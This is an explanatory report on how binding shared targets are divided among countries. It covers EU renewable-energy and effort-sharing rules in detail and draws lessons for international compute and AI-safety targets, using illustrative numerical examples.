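# Dividing a Binding Shared Target for AI Compute or Safety among Countries

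## What it means to divide a shared target among countries

A shared target is a total that a group of countries jointly commits to reach or not to exceed. The part each country takes on is its national contribution. Governments have tried to divide such targets in energy, climate policy, ozone protection and defence, and each time they had to settle how much each country contributes, who checks, and what happens after a shortfall. The same questions arise for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments set goals for computing capacity and researchers propose shared limits on it or a shared safety effort. No known agreement in force divides a binding AI target among countries, so the evidence on how such a division works comes from those other fields.

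A law can bind a group to a total without binding any member to a part of it. By 2030 the European Union (EU) must draw 42.5% of its final energy consumption from renewable sources. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025), a German political foundation, notes that EU lawmakers gave up binding national targets. Each country now names its own contribution, and *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999* (2018) requires member states to "collectively ensure" that these contributions add up to at least the target. If the contributions fall short, no rule assigns the missing part to a particular state. The only fixed minimum for each state's overall renewable share is the level that EU law required of it for 2020.

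### Three meanings of "binding"

The word "binding" covers three questions: whom an obligation falls on, whether it requires a result or an effort, and which court or body can hold a country to it.

Climate treaties differ in whom they bind. In its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice read the 2015 Paris Agreement as imposing both collective and individual obligations. The temperature goal is "addressed to all parties as a whole", but each party must prepare, communicate and maintain its own pledge. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, set binding individual emissions targets for 37 developed and transition-economy states and the EU, averaging 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. In the Court's view, a state that missed its target may have committed an internationally wrongful act.

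Lawyers also distinguish an obligation of result, which a country meets only by producing the outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which it meets by trying hard enough. Submitting a Paris pledge is an obligation of result. Carrying it out is an obligation of conduct, so a country owes best efforts and "not a guarantee", in the words of the International Court of Justice as quoted in the CAUL OER Collective's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, an open textbook chapter. The court rejected the general rule that obligations of conduct are less demanding, which seems right. A country can meet a low numerical target by accident, for instance during a recession, while a duty to use all available means may demand a great deal of it.

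A treaty as a whole either binds or does not, but its provisions vary in how clearly they set a standard, how they word it, how precise they are and who oversees them. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, argues that the judges strengthened the Paris pledges in content, wording and precision, while oversight stayed weak. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has taken up the cases of 171 parties over the duty to submit a pledge, but its rules forbid it to examine what a pledge contains. The stocktake held every five years assesses the parties only as a group. Rajamani acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings and admires the opinion, so her doubts about its practical effect carry some weight. National courts can provide some of the missing oversight. Rajamani reports that in January 2026 the Hague District Court held Dutch climate policy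 unlawful because it did not contribute equitably to the worldwide effort.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a member state to court through infringement proceedings. For renewable energy, Ariadne (2024), a German research project on the energy transition, considers these proceedings permissible when the EU as a whole has fallen behind its planned path, the state has missed a national reference value, and the state then takes no additional measures. Ariadne also asks the Commission to clarify the role of these proceedings, so the legal position was not obvious even to specialists.

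### The cycle from target to revision

Most schemes at least begin the same series of steps. Countries agree on a shared target, then either use an allocation key (a rule or formula) to divide it into national contributions or let each country pick its own. Each country then writes a national plan. For example, EU states had to submit draft plans for 2021 to 2030 by the end of 2018 and final plans by the end of 2019. In between, the Commission could recommend changes, and a state that declined a recommendation had to publish its reasons.

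Once the plan is running, the country reports what it has done, usually every year, against a baseline, which is the year or level from which its contribution counts. Someone outside the country then has to review the report. EU states submit greenhouse gas inventories annually, and the Commission checks them and may prepare its own estimates where a state sends no data. Every two years the Commission also assesses whether each state, and the EU as a whole, is making enough progress, which is a separate task because a state can report accurately and still make too little progress.

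The corrective step is whatever a country must do, pay or lose after a shortfall. An EU state behind on renewable energy can adopt new national measures or pay into an EU fund that tenders for new projects. If it pays, it gets statistical credit for the projects' output in proportion to its payment. Many schemes also contain flexibilities, which let a country meet its contribution by saving, borrowing or trading units.

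Each round ends with a revision and then the process starts again, as when Paris parties submit new pledges every five years. Revising the shared total is harder than revising each country's share, and countries may not even agree on whether they have revised it. The Paris text aims to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The judges interpreted later conference decisions as making 1.5°C the primary goal, but Rajamani objects that the same decisions reaffirm the whole range.

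### The ambition gap and the delivery gap

Suppose three countries agree to build 100 units of something by 2030. Country A promises 45, B promises 30 and C promises 15. The promises total 90, and the 10 units missing from the target are the ambition gap. By 2030, A has built its 45, but B has built only 24 and C only 13. The group has built 82 units, and the 8 units promised but not built are the delivery gap.

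The target is 18 short, and the two parts of that shortfall call for different remedies. Forcing B and C to make good everything they promised would bring the total to 90 and no further. No country has broken its word over the other 10, so there is nobody to penalise for them; somebody has to promise more. (For a limit, the signs reverse. An ambition gap then means that the amounts countries allow themselves add up to more than the total.)

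The European Union regulation treats the ambition gap and the delivery gap in separate articles. If the states' draft plans for renewable energy add up to too little, the Commission must recommend higher figures to the states whose contributions it deems insufficient when judged against a formula. It also assumes a contribution for any state that has sent no draft, so that missing drafts do not distort the total. If the final plans still fall short, the Commission must propose measures at EU level, and responsibility for the remaining ambition gap passes from the states to the EU. For a delivery gap, a state below its own reference point must put additional measures in place within a year if the EU as a whole has also missed its reference point. If the EU has met its reference point because other states did more than their part, the state must explain how it will catch up, and the Commission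 can send it recommendations.

### Five allocation keys

Researchers who study burden-sharing often use the same few principles to divide a target. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) covers past shares, equal amounts per person, ability to pay and cost-effectiveness. *30.000 ways to reach 55% decarbonization of the European electricity sector* (2021) compares several such principles by using each to divide the same carbon budget among European countries. A fifth approach is for countries to negotiate their shares, as they did for Kyoto.

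| Key | Whom it favours when the target is a limit | Whom it favours when the target is an amount to build or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Past share | Countries that already use or emit the most | Countries that start with little |
| Equal amount per person | Populous countries with low use per head | Countries with high output per head |
| Ability to pay | Poorer countries | Poorer countries |
| Cheapest potential | Countries where cuts are expensive | Countries where building is expensive |
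| Negotiated number | Countries whose refusal would sink the deal | Countries whose refusal would sink the deal |

The first two rows are reversed because a share of a limit is a permission, which countries want to be large, while a share of an amount to build is a duty, which they usually want to be small. According to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, principles of sovereignty or equality generally establish a right to some level of use, while principles of capability or cost-effectiveness establish a duty to contribute.

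Every key has its critics. Past share, also called grandfathering, rewards countries that were slow to change. Equal amounts per person would place heavy demands on many high-income countries, so their consent is hard to get. Ability to pay is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), sometimes adjusted for local prices. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) records the objection that this measure reflects only present wealth, not how countries acquired it. Cheapest potential keeps the total cost low but can assign the work to countries that did little to cause the problem. One way to avoid this is to place the work where it costs least and use another key to determine who pays for it.

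In practice, governments combine several allocation keys. EU states setting a renewable contribution must consider, among other things, GDP per head, cost-effective potential, geography and early efforts, and then indicate which circumstances they took into account. Countries can use this kind of freedom to favour themselves. Rajamani notes that countries defending their Paris pledges as fair have used objective indicators in subjective and self-serving ways. Suppose two countries must share a limit of 100 units. One has 20 million people and 80% of past emissions, and the other has 80 million people and 20%. If the first bases its claim on its share of past emissions and the second on equal amounts per person, each claims 80 units. Their claims total 160 units, even though each country has applied a respectable principle correctly.

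### Compute as something to divide

Developers build AI systems using data, algorithms and processing power, known as compute. Compute comes from specialised chips, and the largest AI systems need thousands of them, housed in data centres that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify training, in which a system learns from data, as the most compute-intensive part of development.

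Compute is measured in two units. FLOP counts the floating point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal places) in a computation, and FLOP/s counts how many a machine performs each second. A data centre running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days; one running at a tenth of the speed takes about 116 days. A target for capacity should therefore be set in FLOP/s, or in H100-equivalents, which express a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. A limit on the size of a training run should be set in FLOP, because capping a country's FLOP/s slows a large run without ruling it out.

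Compute is easier to count than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy and send abroad unnoticed. Chips are physical objects, large data centres use enough power to be noticed, and few firms can make the most advanced parts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief lists the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their location among the things that outsiders could verify.

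Counting compute is harder between rivals. Smugglers can move chips, and developers can rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction, so a scheme that assigns compute to countries has to decide whether a chip belongs to the country where it is located, where its owner is based or where its user is based. Better methods would build the checking into the hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates of what it would take to develop a version that states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Counting compute also has a limit that inspection can't remove, because developers get more capability from each FLOP as algorithms improve, and some specialised systems with dangerous abilities may need little compute.

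### Floors, ceilings and free riders

A floor is an amount that countries agree to reach, such as computing capacity to be built, and a ceiling is an amount they agree not to exceed. For compute, whether the target is a floor or a ceiling changes what each country wants to do when it isn't being monitored.

Many countries want more capacity anyway. Sastry and colleagues found governments investing in domestic compute and subsidising access to it in 2024, and a country that hosts a data centre keeps much of the benefit. With a capacity floor, the more likely problems are that governments will claim credit for capacity that companies would have built regardless, or that they will bid against one another for the same chips.

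Under a ceiling, a country that holds back bears the whole loss from doing so, while every country shares the benefit of lower risk. Suppose that a country loses 3 by holding back and brings each of ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each is 7 ahead. If one country carries on while the other nine hold back, it gains 9 and loses nothing. Each country does best by leaving restraint to the others, but if they all do that, nobody gains. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It may be worse with AI than in this example, because a country that carries on could also pull ahead of its rivals.

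A shared safety effort takes the form of a floor, since countries promise to spend or do at least a certain amount, but it creates much the same incentives as a ceiling. Once researchers publish a method for making AI systems safer, countries that paid nothing can use it too.

A penalty can deter a country from breaching the agreement. In the example, a breach is worth 2 more than holding back, so a penalty that is certain to follow must exceed 2. If other countries would detect only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 4. Proposed treaties for a worldwide ceiling on compute therefore depend heavily on how well countries can count one another's chips.

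## The EU renewable energy target and its self-set national contributions

The European Union has used two methods to divide a minimum target for renewable energy among its member states. For 2020, it set a Union target of 20% of final energy consumption and gave every member state a binding national target. For 2030, it made the target binding only on the Union as a whole and let each state propose its own contribution. The member states and the way they measure renewable energy stayed nearly the same, so the two decades allow a rough before-and-after comparison, although energy prices, technology and the size of the target also changed.

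### From national targets to a Union target

The national targets for 2020 ran from 10% for Malta to 49% for Sweden. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2019) lists them beside the shares that states had reached in 2017. Only 11 of the then 28 members had met their targets. The Netherlands stood at 6.6% against a target of 14%, and France at 16.3% against 23%. Yet in 2020 the EU exceeded its own target with a share of about 22%, and France, at about 19%, was the only one of the remaining 27 states to miss its target. Several others met theirs by buying statistical credit from states with a surplus. The pandemic also raised the renewable share by cutting total energy use.

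Lawmakers had dropped national targets for the following decade before they knew any of this. Nouicer, Kehoe and colleagues (2020), in *The EU Clean Energy Package (2020 ed.)*, trace the decision to the EU's limited legal powers over its members' energy affairs and to growing Euroscepticism. Governments would stay free to shape their own energy policies, and in exchange they accepted detailed planning and reporting duties, which the Commission would use to keep the EU as a whole on course for its target. Nouicer and colleagues doubted even then that this soft approach would close the gaps.

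The EU's 2030 target was originally 32%. A 2023 amendment raised it to 42.5%, so states that had written their plans for the lower figure had to revisit them.

### The national plans

Each state makes its promise in its national energy and climate plan. The Governance Regulation, (EU) 2018/1999, requires each plan to give the state's intended renewable share for 2030, a path towards it, the policies the state will use and the investment they need. The plan must also project how the energy system would develop under existing policies alone. Outsiders can then compare the two to see how much of the promise depends on policies that do not exist yet. For this reason, CAN Europe (2026), a network of climate groups, wants any new template to keep projections both with and without additional measures.

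Halfway through the decade, each state either updates its plan or explains why it needs no update. An update may keep or raise the state's renewable contribution but may not lower it. This protects the total against backsliding, but it also gives a cautious government a reason to start low, since it cannot later reduce a contribution that proves too high.

Final updates to the national plans were due by 30 June 2024, but only ten states had sent one by 1 September, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. In November the Commission opened infringement procedures against 13 states. Most of them then submitted their plans, and by the end of April 2025 only those of Belgium, Estonia and Poland were missing. The Commission had an easy case because failing to send a plan plainly breaks the law, while sending an unambitious one does not.

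The reports that follow a plan come at different intervals:

| Frequency | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | States | Greenhouse gas inventories | 15 January (preliminary), 15 March (final) |
| Every year | States | Early estimate of the previous year's emissions | 31 July |
| Every year | Commission | State of the Energy Union report | 31 October |
| Every two years | States | Progress on the whole plan, including renewables | 15 March, from 2023 |
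| Every two years | States | Climate policies and emissions projections | 15 March, from 2021 |
| Every two years | Commission | Assessment of progress by each state and by the EU | 31 October, from 2021 |

So emissions get closer attention than renewables. The EU also sets binding yearly emission limits for each state under separate rules. Drafts of the next full plans, for 2031 to 2040, are due by 1 January 2028, and final versions are due a year later.

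### The formula

Because national shares are percentages, the Commission averages them rather than adding them up, weighting each share by the energy that the state expects to consume in 2030. If one country uses 80 units of energy, 30% of it renewable, and another uses 20 units, 50% of it renewable, their combined share is 34%.

When that average falls below the Union target, the Commission has to decide whose pledges are too low. It uses the allocation key in Annex II of the regulation, which gives each state a benchmark made of five parts:

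Benchmark for 2030 = 2020 target + flat part + GDP part + potential part + interconnection part

The first part is the state's binding target for 2020. The other four divide the increase the Union needs, which under the current target is 42.5 − 20 = 22.5 percentage points.

The flat part supplies 30% of the increase, so every state takes on the same 6.75 percentage points regardless of its wealth or climate.

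The GDP part also accounts for 30%, but richer states take on more of it. The key compares each state's price-adjusted GDP per head with the EU average over 2013 to 2017, and caps the result at 150% of that average. Without the cap, a very small and very rich country such as Luxembourg could face an increase it has no room to deliver.

The potential part supplies another 30% and depends on PRIMES, an energy model the Commission uses for its scenarios. A state takes on more of this part the further its modelled share for 2030 lies above its 2020 target. A state's benchmark therefore depends partly on assumptions about costs and technology that its government may not share.

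The remaining 10% reflects interconnection, the capacity of a state's power lines to its neighbours relative to its total generating capacity. A well-connected country can sell surplus wind power abroad and buy electricity on still days, which makes a high renewable share easier to manage. The key also caps this component at 150% of the EU average, using 2017 data.

An invented country, Norland, illustrates how the parts combine. Its 2020 target is 16%, and its GDP per head is 80% of the EU average. In the model, it reaches 43% by 2030, an increase of 27 points, compared with an average increase of 22.5 points in the same scenario. Its interconnection is 180% of the average. The annex fixes how much each part must contribute across the EU but doesn't give the arithmetic for each state, so the example assumes that a state's portion is proportional to its index and that the indices still average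 100% after they are capped.

| Part | EU average (points) | Norland's index | Norland's portion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 target | 20.00 | – | 16.00 |
| Flat | 6.75 | – | 6.75 |
| GDP per head | 6.75 | 80% | 5.40 |
| Potential | 6.75 | 120% | 8.10 |
| Interconnection | 2.25 | 150% (capped from 180%) | 3.38 |
| Total | 42.50 | | 39.63 |

Norland's benchmark is 39.6%, which is below the Union target. To reach its benchmark, Norland must add 23.6 points, slightly more than the EU average, because its wind or solar potential raises its contribution by more than its modest income lowers it. If its GDP per head were twice the EU average, the cap would limit the GDP part to 10.1 points, instead of the 13.5 that full proportionality would give. Under the old 32% target, the Union's increase was only 12 points, and the same indices would have given Norland a benchmark of 28.6%.

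The formula starts from the share of renewable energy a state was obliged to reach by 2020, not the share it actually reached. Sweden had reached 54.5% by 2017 against a target of 49%, so it could count the extra 5.5 percentage points towards its 2030 benchmark. A state that missed its 2020 target has to make up the difference first. This baseline is fairer than the actual share, which would have rewarded states that had fallen behind.

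No state has to adopt the result. The formula is indicative under the annex, and the Commission must also weigh any special circumstances a state describes in its plan.

### What states offered

The first draft plans, written for the 32% target, show how far governments strayed from the formula when they were free to do so. The European Commission published the two sets of figures side by side in 2019:

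| State | 2020 target (%) | Formula result for 2030 (%) | Draft pledge for 2030 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 23 | 34 | 45 | +11 |
| Spain | 20 | 32 | 42 | +10 |
| Denmark | 30 | 46 | 55 | +9 |
| Germany | 18 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| France | 23 | 33 | 32 | −1 |
| Poland | 15 | 25 | 21 | −4 |
| Belgium | 13 | 25 | 18.3 | −6.7 |
| Slovenia | 25 | 37 | 27 | −10 |
| Malta (lower of two figures) | 10 | 21 | 10.6 | −10.4 |

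Eleven states pledged at least as much as the formula called for, and 14 pledged less. Ireland and Sweden offered scenarios without confirming a pledge, and the United Kingdom, then still a member, offered nothing. Slovenia proposed to raise its 2020 target by two percentage points by 2030.

Three states had no confirmed pledge, so the Commission reported the Union's ambition gap as a range. For these states, it used the formula result as the optimistic assumption and, as the cautious one, the lower of the state's own projection under existing policies and an older EU reference scenario. The Commission calculated that if those three states and the 14 below the formula all moved up to their benchmarks, the EU would reach 33%, one percentage point more than it needed.

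That spare point came from countries such as Spain and Denmark, which had promised more than their benchmarks. A state below its own benchmark could hope that their surplus would make up for its shortfall. The Heinrich Böll Foundation worries that when only the total counts, one government's extra effort can offset another's inaction. The effect of a pledge also depends on how much energy the country uses. Malta was furthest below its benchmark, but it uses so little energy that its pledge hardly changes the EU average, while a single point from Germany or France changes it noticeably.

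### What follows a shortfall

The regulation sets three reference points for each state. The state should have completed 18% of the increase between its 2020 target and its 2030 contribution by 2022, 43% by 2025 and 65% by 2027. If Norland adopts its benchmark as its contribution, it should reach 20.3%, 26.2% and 31.4% in those years. The same percentages apply to the Union's path, which passes through about 24%, 29.7% and 34.6%.

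Suppose Norland reaches only 24% in 2025. The Commission must then send it a recommendation, after taking account of large renewable projects that investors have already committed to build. Norland must respond to the recommendation in its next progress report.

If the Union has also missed its reference point, Norland must take additional measures within a year, enough to cover the 2.2-point gap. For a country that uses 100 terawatt-hours of energy a year, that means another 2.2 terawatt-hours from renewable sources. It can add wind and solar farms at home, raise the renewable share in heating or transport, use one of the EU's schemes for cooperating with other states, or pay into the renewable energy financing mechanism, an EU fund for new projects.

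The mechanism awards support by auction to the projects that ask for the least money, so Norland could earn its credit from a solar farm in a sunnier country if the host country agrees. The mechanism can also draw on EU funds or private money, and output financed this way counts towards the Union target but not towards any state's contribution. In principle, the EU can use this money to fill an ambition gap for which no state is responsible. But the law describes a state's payment as voluntary, so the mechanism makes it easier for willing governments to catch up without putting pressure on the rest.

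A stricter rule applies to the only fixed national minimum, each state's 2020 target. A state that falls below it has one year to take measures that close the gap, regardless of the Union's progress. If it closes the gap, the law treats it as having complied throughout. France missed its 2020 target and so began the new decade below the minimum.

If the countries collectively fall short, Articles 31 and 32 of the regulation allow the Commission only to make recommendations and take measures at EU level. The Commission cannot rewrite a national pledge or impose specific targets on individual states. The Heinrich Böll Foundation incorrectly states that it can impose such targets.

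The timetable weakens the procedure further. The Commission assesses progress in October of every odd-numbered year, and the states' progress reports covering 2025 are not due until March 2027. The Commission would therefore identify a missed 2025 reference point in October 2027, and the additional measures would follow by autumn 2028. Measures for a missed 2027 reference point would follow by autumn 2030, a few weeks before the target is due. Wind farms and power lines take years to build, so measures that late could hardly affect the result.

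### Results so far

Renewables supplied 25.2% of the EU's energy in 2024, about twice the share of 13 years earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on renewables roadmap as 2030 targets loom* (2026). Capital's *UE schimbă regulile pentru energia regenerabilă*, a Romanian news report, cites Euronews for a 2025 share of 26.2%, which comes from a draft Commission impact assessment that Euronews obtained in September 2026. Antena 3's *La Bruxelles se pregătește schimbarea strategiei pentru energia regenerabilă după 2030* describes the 26.2% as a share of electricity alone, but only a share of all energy fits the 2024 figure.

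The updated national plans, which the Commission assessed in 2025, would bring the EU to about 41% renewable energy by 2030, 1.5 points short of its target. According to the draft, even 41% could be hard to reach at the current rate of progress.

The EU's progress so far supports the warning. Its renewable share was 26.2% in 2025, 3.5 points below the reference point of 29.7% for that year. To reach 42.5% by 2030, the EU would have to add almost 3.3 points a year, but it added only one point between 2024 and 2025. At that pace it would finish at about 31%, below even the old target of 32%. Growth may well speed up, since several large projects can start operating in the same year, but on present figures the likely delivery gap is several times larger than the ambition gap.

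The EU's 42.5% renewable energy target is difficult to meet partly for physical reasons. Capital reports that renewables produced nearly half of the EU's electricity in 2025, but congested grids and a lack of storage prevented the system from using all of it. Electricity also meets only 23% of energy demand, a share that has not changed for a decade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU electrification plan aims to cut fossil imports by €260b*. Even if all electricity were renewable, it would therefore provide little more than half of the target unless more cars, heating systems and factories switched to electricity. The rest has to come from sources such as biomass and renewable heat.

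### Whether anyone is answerable

Critics argue that an EU target without national obligations leaves nobody responsible for meeting it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation says that governments rarely improve their plans when the Commission asks them to, that violations go unpunished, and that the gap between targets and expected progress keeps growing. Defenders can reply that the formula, the publicity around it and the prospect of EU money push governments to promise more than they otherwise would.

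Some evidence supports letting countries set their own contributions. In 2019, draft contributions fell short of the EU's 32% renewable energy target, while current contributions add up to about 41%. Governments raised their combined pledges by roughly as much as lawmakers raised the target, though no law assigned any country a figure.

It is much harder to credit the formula with this, because the Union target also rose by 10.5 points, Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported gas expensive and insecure, and renewable power became cheap. Keep the Target's *Keep Europe's Renewable Energy Target*, a campaign page, calls renewables the cheapest source of electricity today. Any of these changes could have persuaded a government to promise more. A proper test would check whether the states that fell below their benchmarks in 2019 later raised their pledges by more than the others. Money is the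 weakest of the three explanations, because a state loses no money by setting a low contribution.

The critics are largely right about delivery, and the reference points make the problem worse because they depend on each state's own pledge. A state that pledges less is therefore less likely to fall behind. Norland, which pledged 39.6%, should have reached 26.2% by 2025, and at 24% it would owe additional measures. If it had pledged only 30%, its reference point would have been 22%, and the same 24% would have put it ahead, with no additional measures owed.

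The ambition gap causes a similar but smaller problem. If every state followed its own path, for a combined 41%, the EU would reach about 29% in 2025, more than half a percentage point below its reference point. No state would have to act, because none would have fallen behind its own path.

Individual states are still answerable to some extent. Because the Union is behind its path, every state below its own reference point will have to take additional measures once the Commission has made its assessment. The Ariadne project considers infringement proceedings permissible against a state that then does nothing. The Commission's assessment in 2027 will be the first real test of whether it is willing to bring such proceedings against a state that has not built the renewable energy it promised.

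The 2020 results suggest that binding national targets help. Seventeen states were below their 2020 targets in 2017, some far below, and of those that stayed in the EU, all but France met them in 2020. A government that expected to miss its target had a reason to buy credit from a neighbour because it was responsible for its own shortfall, whereas under the present system it can hope that the responsibility will fall on others. But the 2020 targets were much lower than the current one, and binding national targets would not be enough to get the missing cross-border grids built.

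### Rules for after 2030

The Commission plans to replace the renewable energy rules and revise the Governance Regulation for the period after 2030. By early October 2026 it had not adopted a proposal for either. It consulted the public on the Governance Regulation until March 2026 and on renewables until June, and it was aiming to publish the renewables proposal by the end of the year.

The draft impact assessment emphasizes investment, grids and storage. Antena 3 reports that the Commission seems reluctant to close the gap simply by adding binding targets, and appears to reject new duties on regional cooperation and joint projects. Companies and other groups told the Commission in workshops that the main problem was poor implementation of the existing rules. A committee of the European Parliament has backed central planning of energy infrastructure, with the Commission in a leading role.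 That would move some of the responsibility for delivery to the EU level, where the target is already set.

CAN Europe, by contrast, asks lawmakers to make the existing national contributions for renewables and energy efficiency binding, and to keep binding EU-wide targets for 2040 as well. This would make each government answerable for its contribution, but it would penalize those that had pledged the most unless lawmakers first raised the low pledges using something like the Annex II formula.

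Even the Union target is in doubt. Spain, Portugal and Luxembourg have asked for a new renewables target for 2040, while other states want a broader clean energy target that could include nuclear power, according to Calea Europeană's *Bruxelles-ul ar putea prezenta până la sfârșitul anului un pachet energetic post-2030*. An EU source told the outlet that the Commission could not favour one energy source over another, because that choice belongs partly to the member states. The Commission will also assess an indicative target for electricity to meet 46% of energy demand by 2040, twice the present share. Each of these options would change which countries find the target easy. Romania, for example, plans to complete two more reactors at Cernavodă, whose output would count towards a clean energy target but not a renewable one.

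## Binding yearly emission limits under EU effort sharing

The EU set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for every member state, a step it avoided for renewable energy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/842* (2018), known as the Effort Sharing Regulation, limits each state's emissions from domestic transport, buildings, agriculture, small industry and waste in every year from 2021 to 2030. The European Commission's *Effort sharing emissions*, a chapter of its 2025 progress report, attributes 66% of the EU's domestic emissions to these sectors, with transport the largest source. Power stations and heavy industry fall under the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), a market in which companies must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit. Outside that market, most emissions come from millions of drivers, households and farmers, so the regulation holds governments responsible.

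The shared target is a ceiling, and lawmakers set the national limits so that they add up to it. This rules out the ambition gap that weak pledges can create for renewables, leaving only the delivery gap.

### From the 1998 agreement to the present limits

The EU first divided an emissions target in June 1998. The Kyoto Protocol required its 15 members at the time to cut their joint emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, and ministers negotiated a separate target for each country. Luxembourg accepted a 28% cut, and Germany and Denmark each accepted a 21% cut. Portugal could raise its emissions by 27% and Greece by 25%, which left the poorer members room for economic growth. A second division, for 2013 to 2020, aimed for a joint 10% cut from 2005 levels in roughly the sectors that the present regulation covers. National limits ranged from a 20% cut to a 20% increase.

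The 2018 regulation set a joint cut of 30% by 2030, again measured from 2005. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/857* (2023) amended it to raise the cut to 40%. National cuts now range from 10% to 50%. EUbusiness notes that this is the first time every member has had to reduce its emissions.

Lawmakers first based each state's target on GDP per head, so richer states took on larger cuts. They then adjusted the targets of states with above-average incomes for cost, because two equally wealthy countries can face very different costs for the same percentage cut. One may have old oil boilers that it can replace cheaply, while the other has already replaced its boilers and has to cut emissions from cattle. The 2023 amendment kept this method. Unlike the renewables formula, the allocation key can't be recalculated from the law, because an annex lists only the resulting percentages.

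Because targets were based on GDP per head, Malta received one well above what it could achieve cost-effectively, and lawmakers responded by giving it more access to one of the flexibilities.

Diritti Comparati's *The revision of the Effort Sharing Regulation* reports that Bulgaria, which had no reduction target before, must now cut emissions by 10%, that Italy's target rose from 33% to 43.7%, and that several northern states have targets of 50%. It also notes that targets rose proportionately much less for the northern states than for Baltic and eastern ones, some of whose targets more than doubled. Poland's target, for example, went from 7% to 17.7%, and Germany's from 38% to 50%. But for a ceiling it makes more sense to compare what each country may still emit. By that measure the revision was stricter for Germany, whose permitted emissions in 2030 fell by about a fifth, from 62% of the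 2005 level to 50%, than for Poland, whose permitted emissions fell by about a ninth, from 93% to 82.3%.

### A straight line for each state

The regulation sets each state an annual emission allocation, in tonnes, because a target for 2030 alone would let a government wait until 2029 to act. The allocations follow a straight line from the state's recent emissions down to its 2030 limit.

The line that sets the yearly limits changes twice between 2021 and 2030. For 2021 and 2022 it ran from average emissions in 2016 to 2018 towards the old 2030 limit. From 2023 to 2025 it bent down towards the new, stricter limit. For 2026 to 2030 the Commission redraws it from average emissions in 2021 to 2023, because lawmakers could not tell in advance how far the pandemic and the war in Ukraine would distort the data. The new line starts three-quarters of the way from 2023 to 2024, which leaves six and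 a quarter years to 2030.

Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 2005 and must cut that by 40%, to a limit of 60 in 2030. If it averaged 84 units a year in 2021 to 2023, its emissions have to fall by 24 units along the line, or 3.84 a year. If it averaged 90, they have to fall by 4.8 a year.

| Average emissions, 2021–2023 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
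| 84 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 338.4 |
| 90 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 348.0 |

Both versions of the country end at the same limit, but the one that emitted more gets 9.6 extra units on the way. Those units aren't all gain, since its additional emissions in 2021 to 2023 counted against its allocations for those years. Even so, the method softens the consequences of cutting late and tightens the allocations of a state that cut early. The renewables formula avoids this by using the 2020 targets as its baseline.

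### Saving, borrowing and buying

Few countries' emissions will follow a straight line exactly, since a cold winter alone can push heating emissions above it. The regulation gives countries five ways to handle the difference.

| Flexibility | Limit | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Saving unused allocation for later years | 75% of the allocation for 2021; for 2022 to 2029, 25% of the allocations up to that year | Same total, emitted later |
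| Borrowing from the following year | 7.5% of that year's allocation until 2025; 5% from 2026 to 2029 | Same total, emitted earlier |
| Transfers between states | 10% of a year's allocation until 2025; 15% from 2026 | Same total, emitted elsewhere |
| Cancelling ETS allowances | Eligible states only; 100 million tonnes for all of them together | More from effort-sharing sectors, less from ETS companies |
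| Credit for carbon that land absorbs | A maximum for each state, half of it usable in each five-year period | More from effort-sharing sectors, set against removals |

The limits on transfers apply to allocation that a state passes on in advance. Once a state has a confirmed surplus for a year, it can transfer that too. The 2023 amendment tightened the limits on saving and borrowing, to encourage earlier action, and loosened those on transfers, to keep the stricter targets affordable.

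The first three flexibilities do not change the sum of all allocations, but they can still raise actual emissions. For example, two states may have allocations of 50 each, with one emitting 44 and the other 55. Without transfers or saving, the second state has to make up its excess of 5 with a later cut, and the first state's 6 spare units lapse. With transfers, the second state covers its excess from the spare units and does not have to make that cut. The group stays within its ceiling of 100 in both cases, but transfers allow its later emissions to be 5 units higher.

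The two links to other climate rules depend on conditions outside the regulation. When a government cancels an ETS allowance, companies have one tonne less to emit. This offsets the government's extra tonne only if allowances are scarce enough that a company would have needed the cancelled one. Credit for land depends on forests and soils that can burn or dry out. Land can also reduce a state's allocations. If a state's land emitted more carbon than it absorbed in 2021 to 2025, the administrator of the register automatically deducts the difference. Lawmakers removed this deduction for 2026 onward, when the land-use rules get their own stricter compliance system.

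A state planning a transfer must first inform a committee of national representatives, and the Commission publishes the range of prices that states have paid. States should spend what they earn from sales on climate action.

### What a state owes after an excess

A state may have to plan corrective action before any breach has been established. Each year the Commission compares the state's past and projected emissions with its allocations, taking into account the flexibilities the state intends to use. If progress is insufficient, the state has three months to submit a corrective action plan. The plan must explain why the state is behind, how it has used and will use EU money, which additional measures it will take, and how much each will reduce emissions. It must also include a strict timetable. The Commission may give an opinion within four months. The state must take "utmost account" of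 that opinion but can depart from it if it gives reasons. The plan, the opinion and the reasons all become public.

After the formal compliance check, Article 9 of the regulation requires the Commission to multiply a state's remaining excess emissions by 1.08 and add the result to its emissions for the following year. The state also may not transfer any of its allocation to other states until it is back in compliance.

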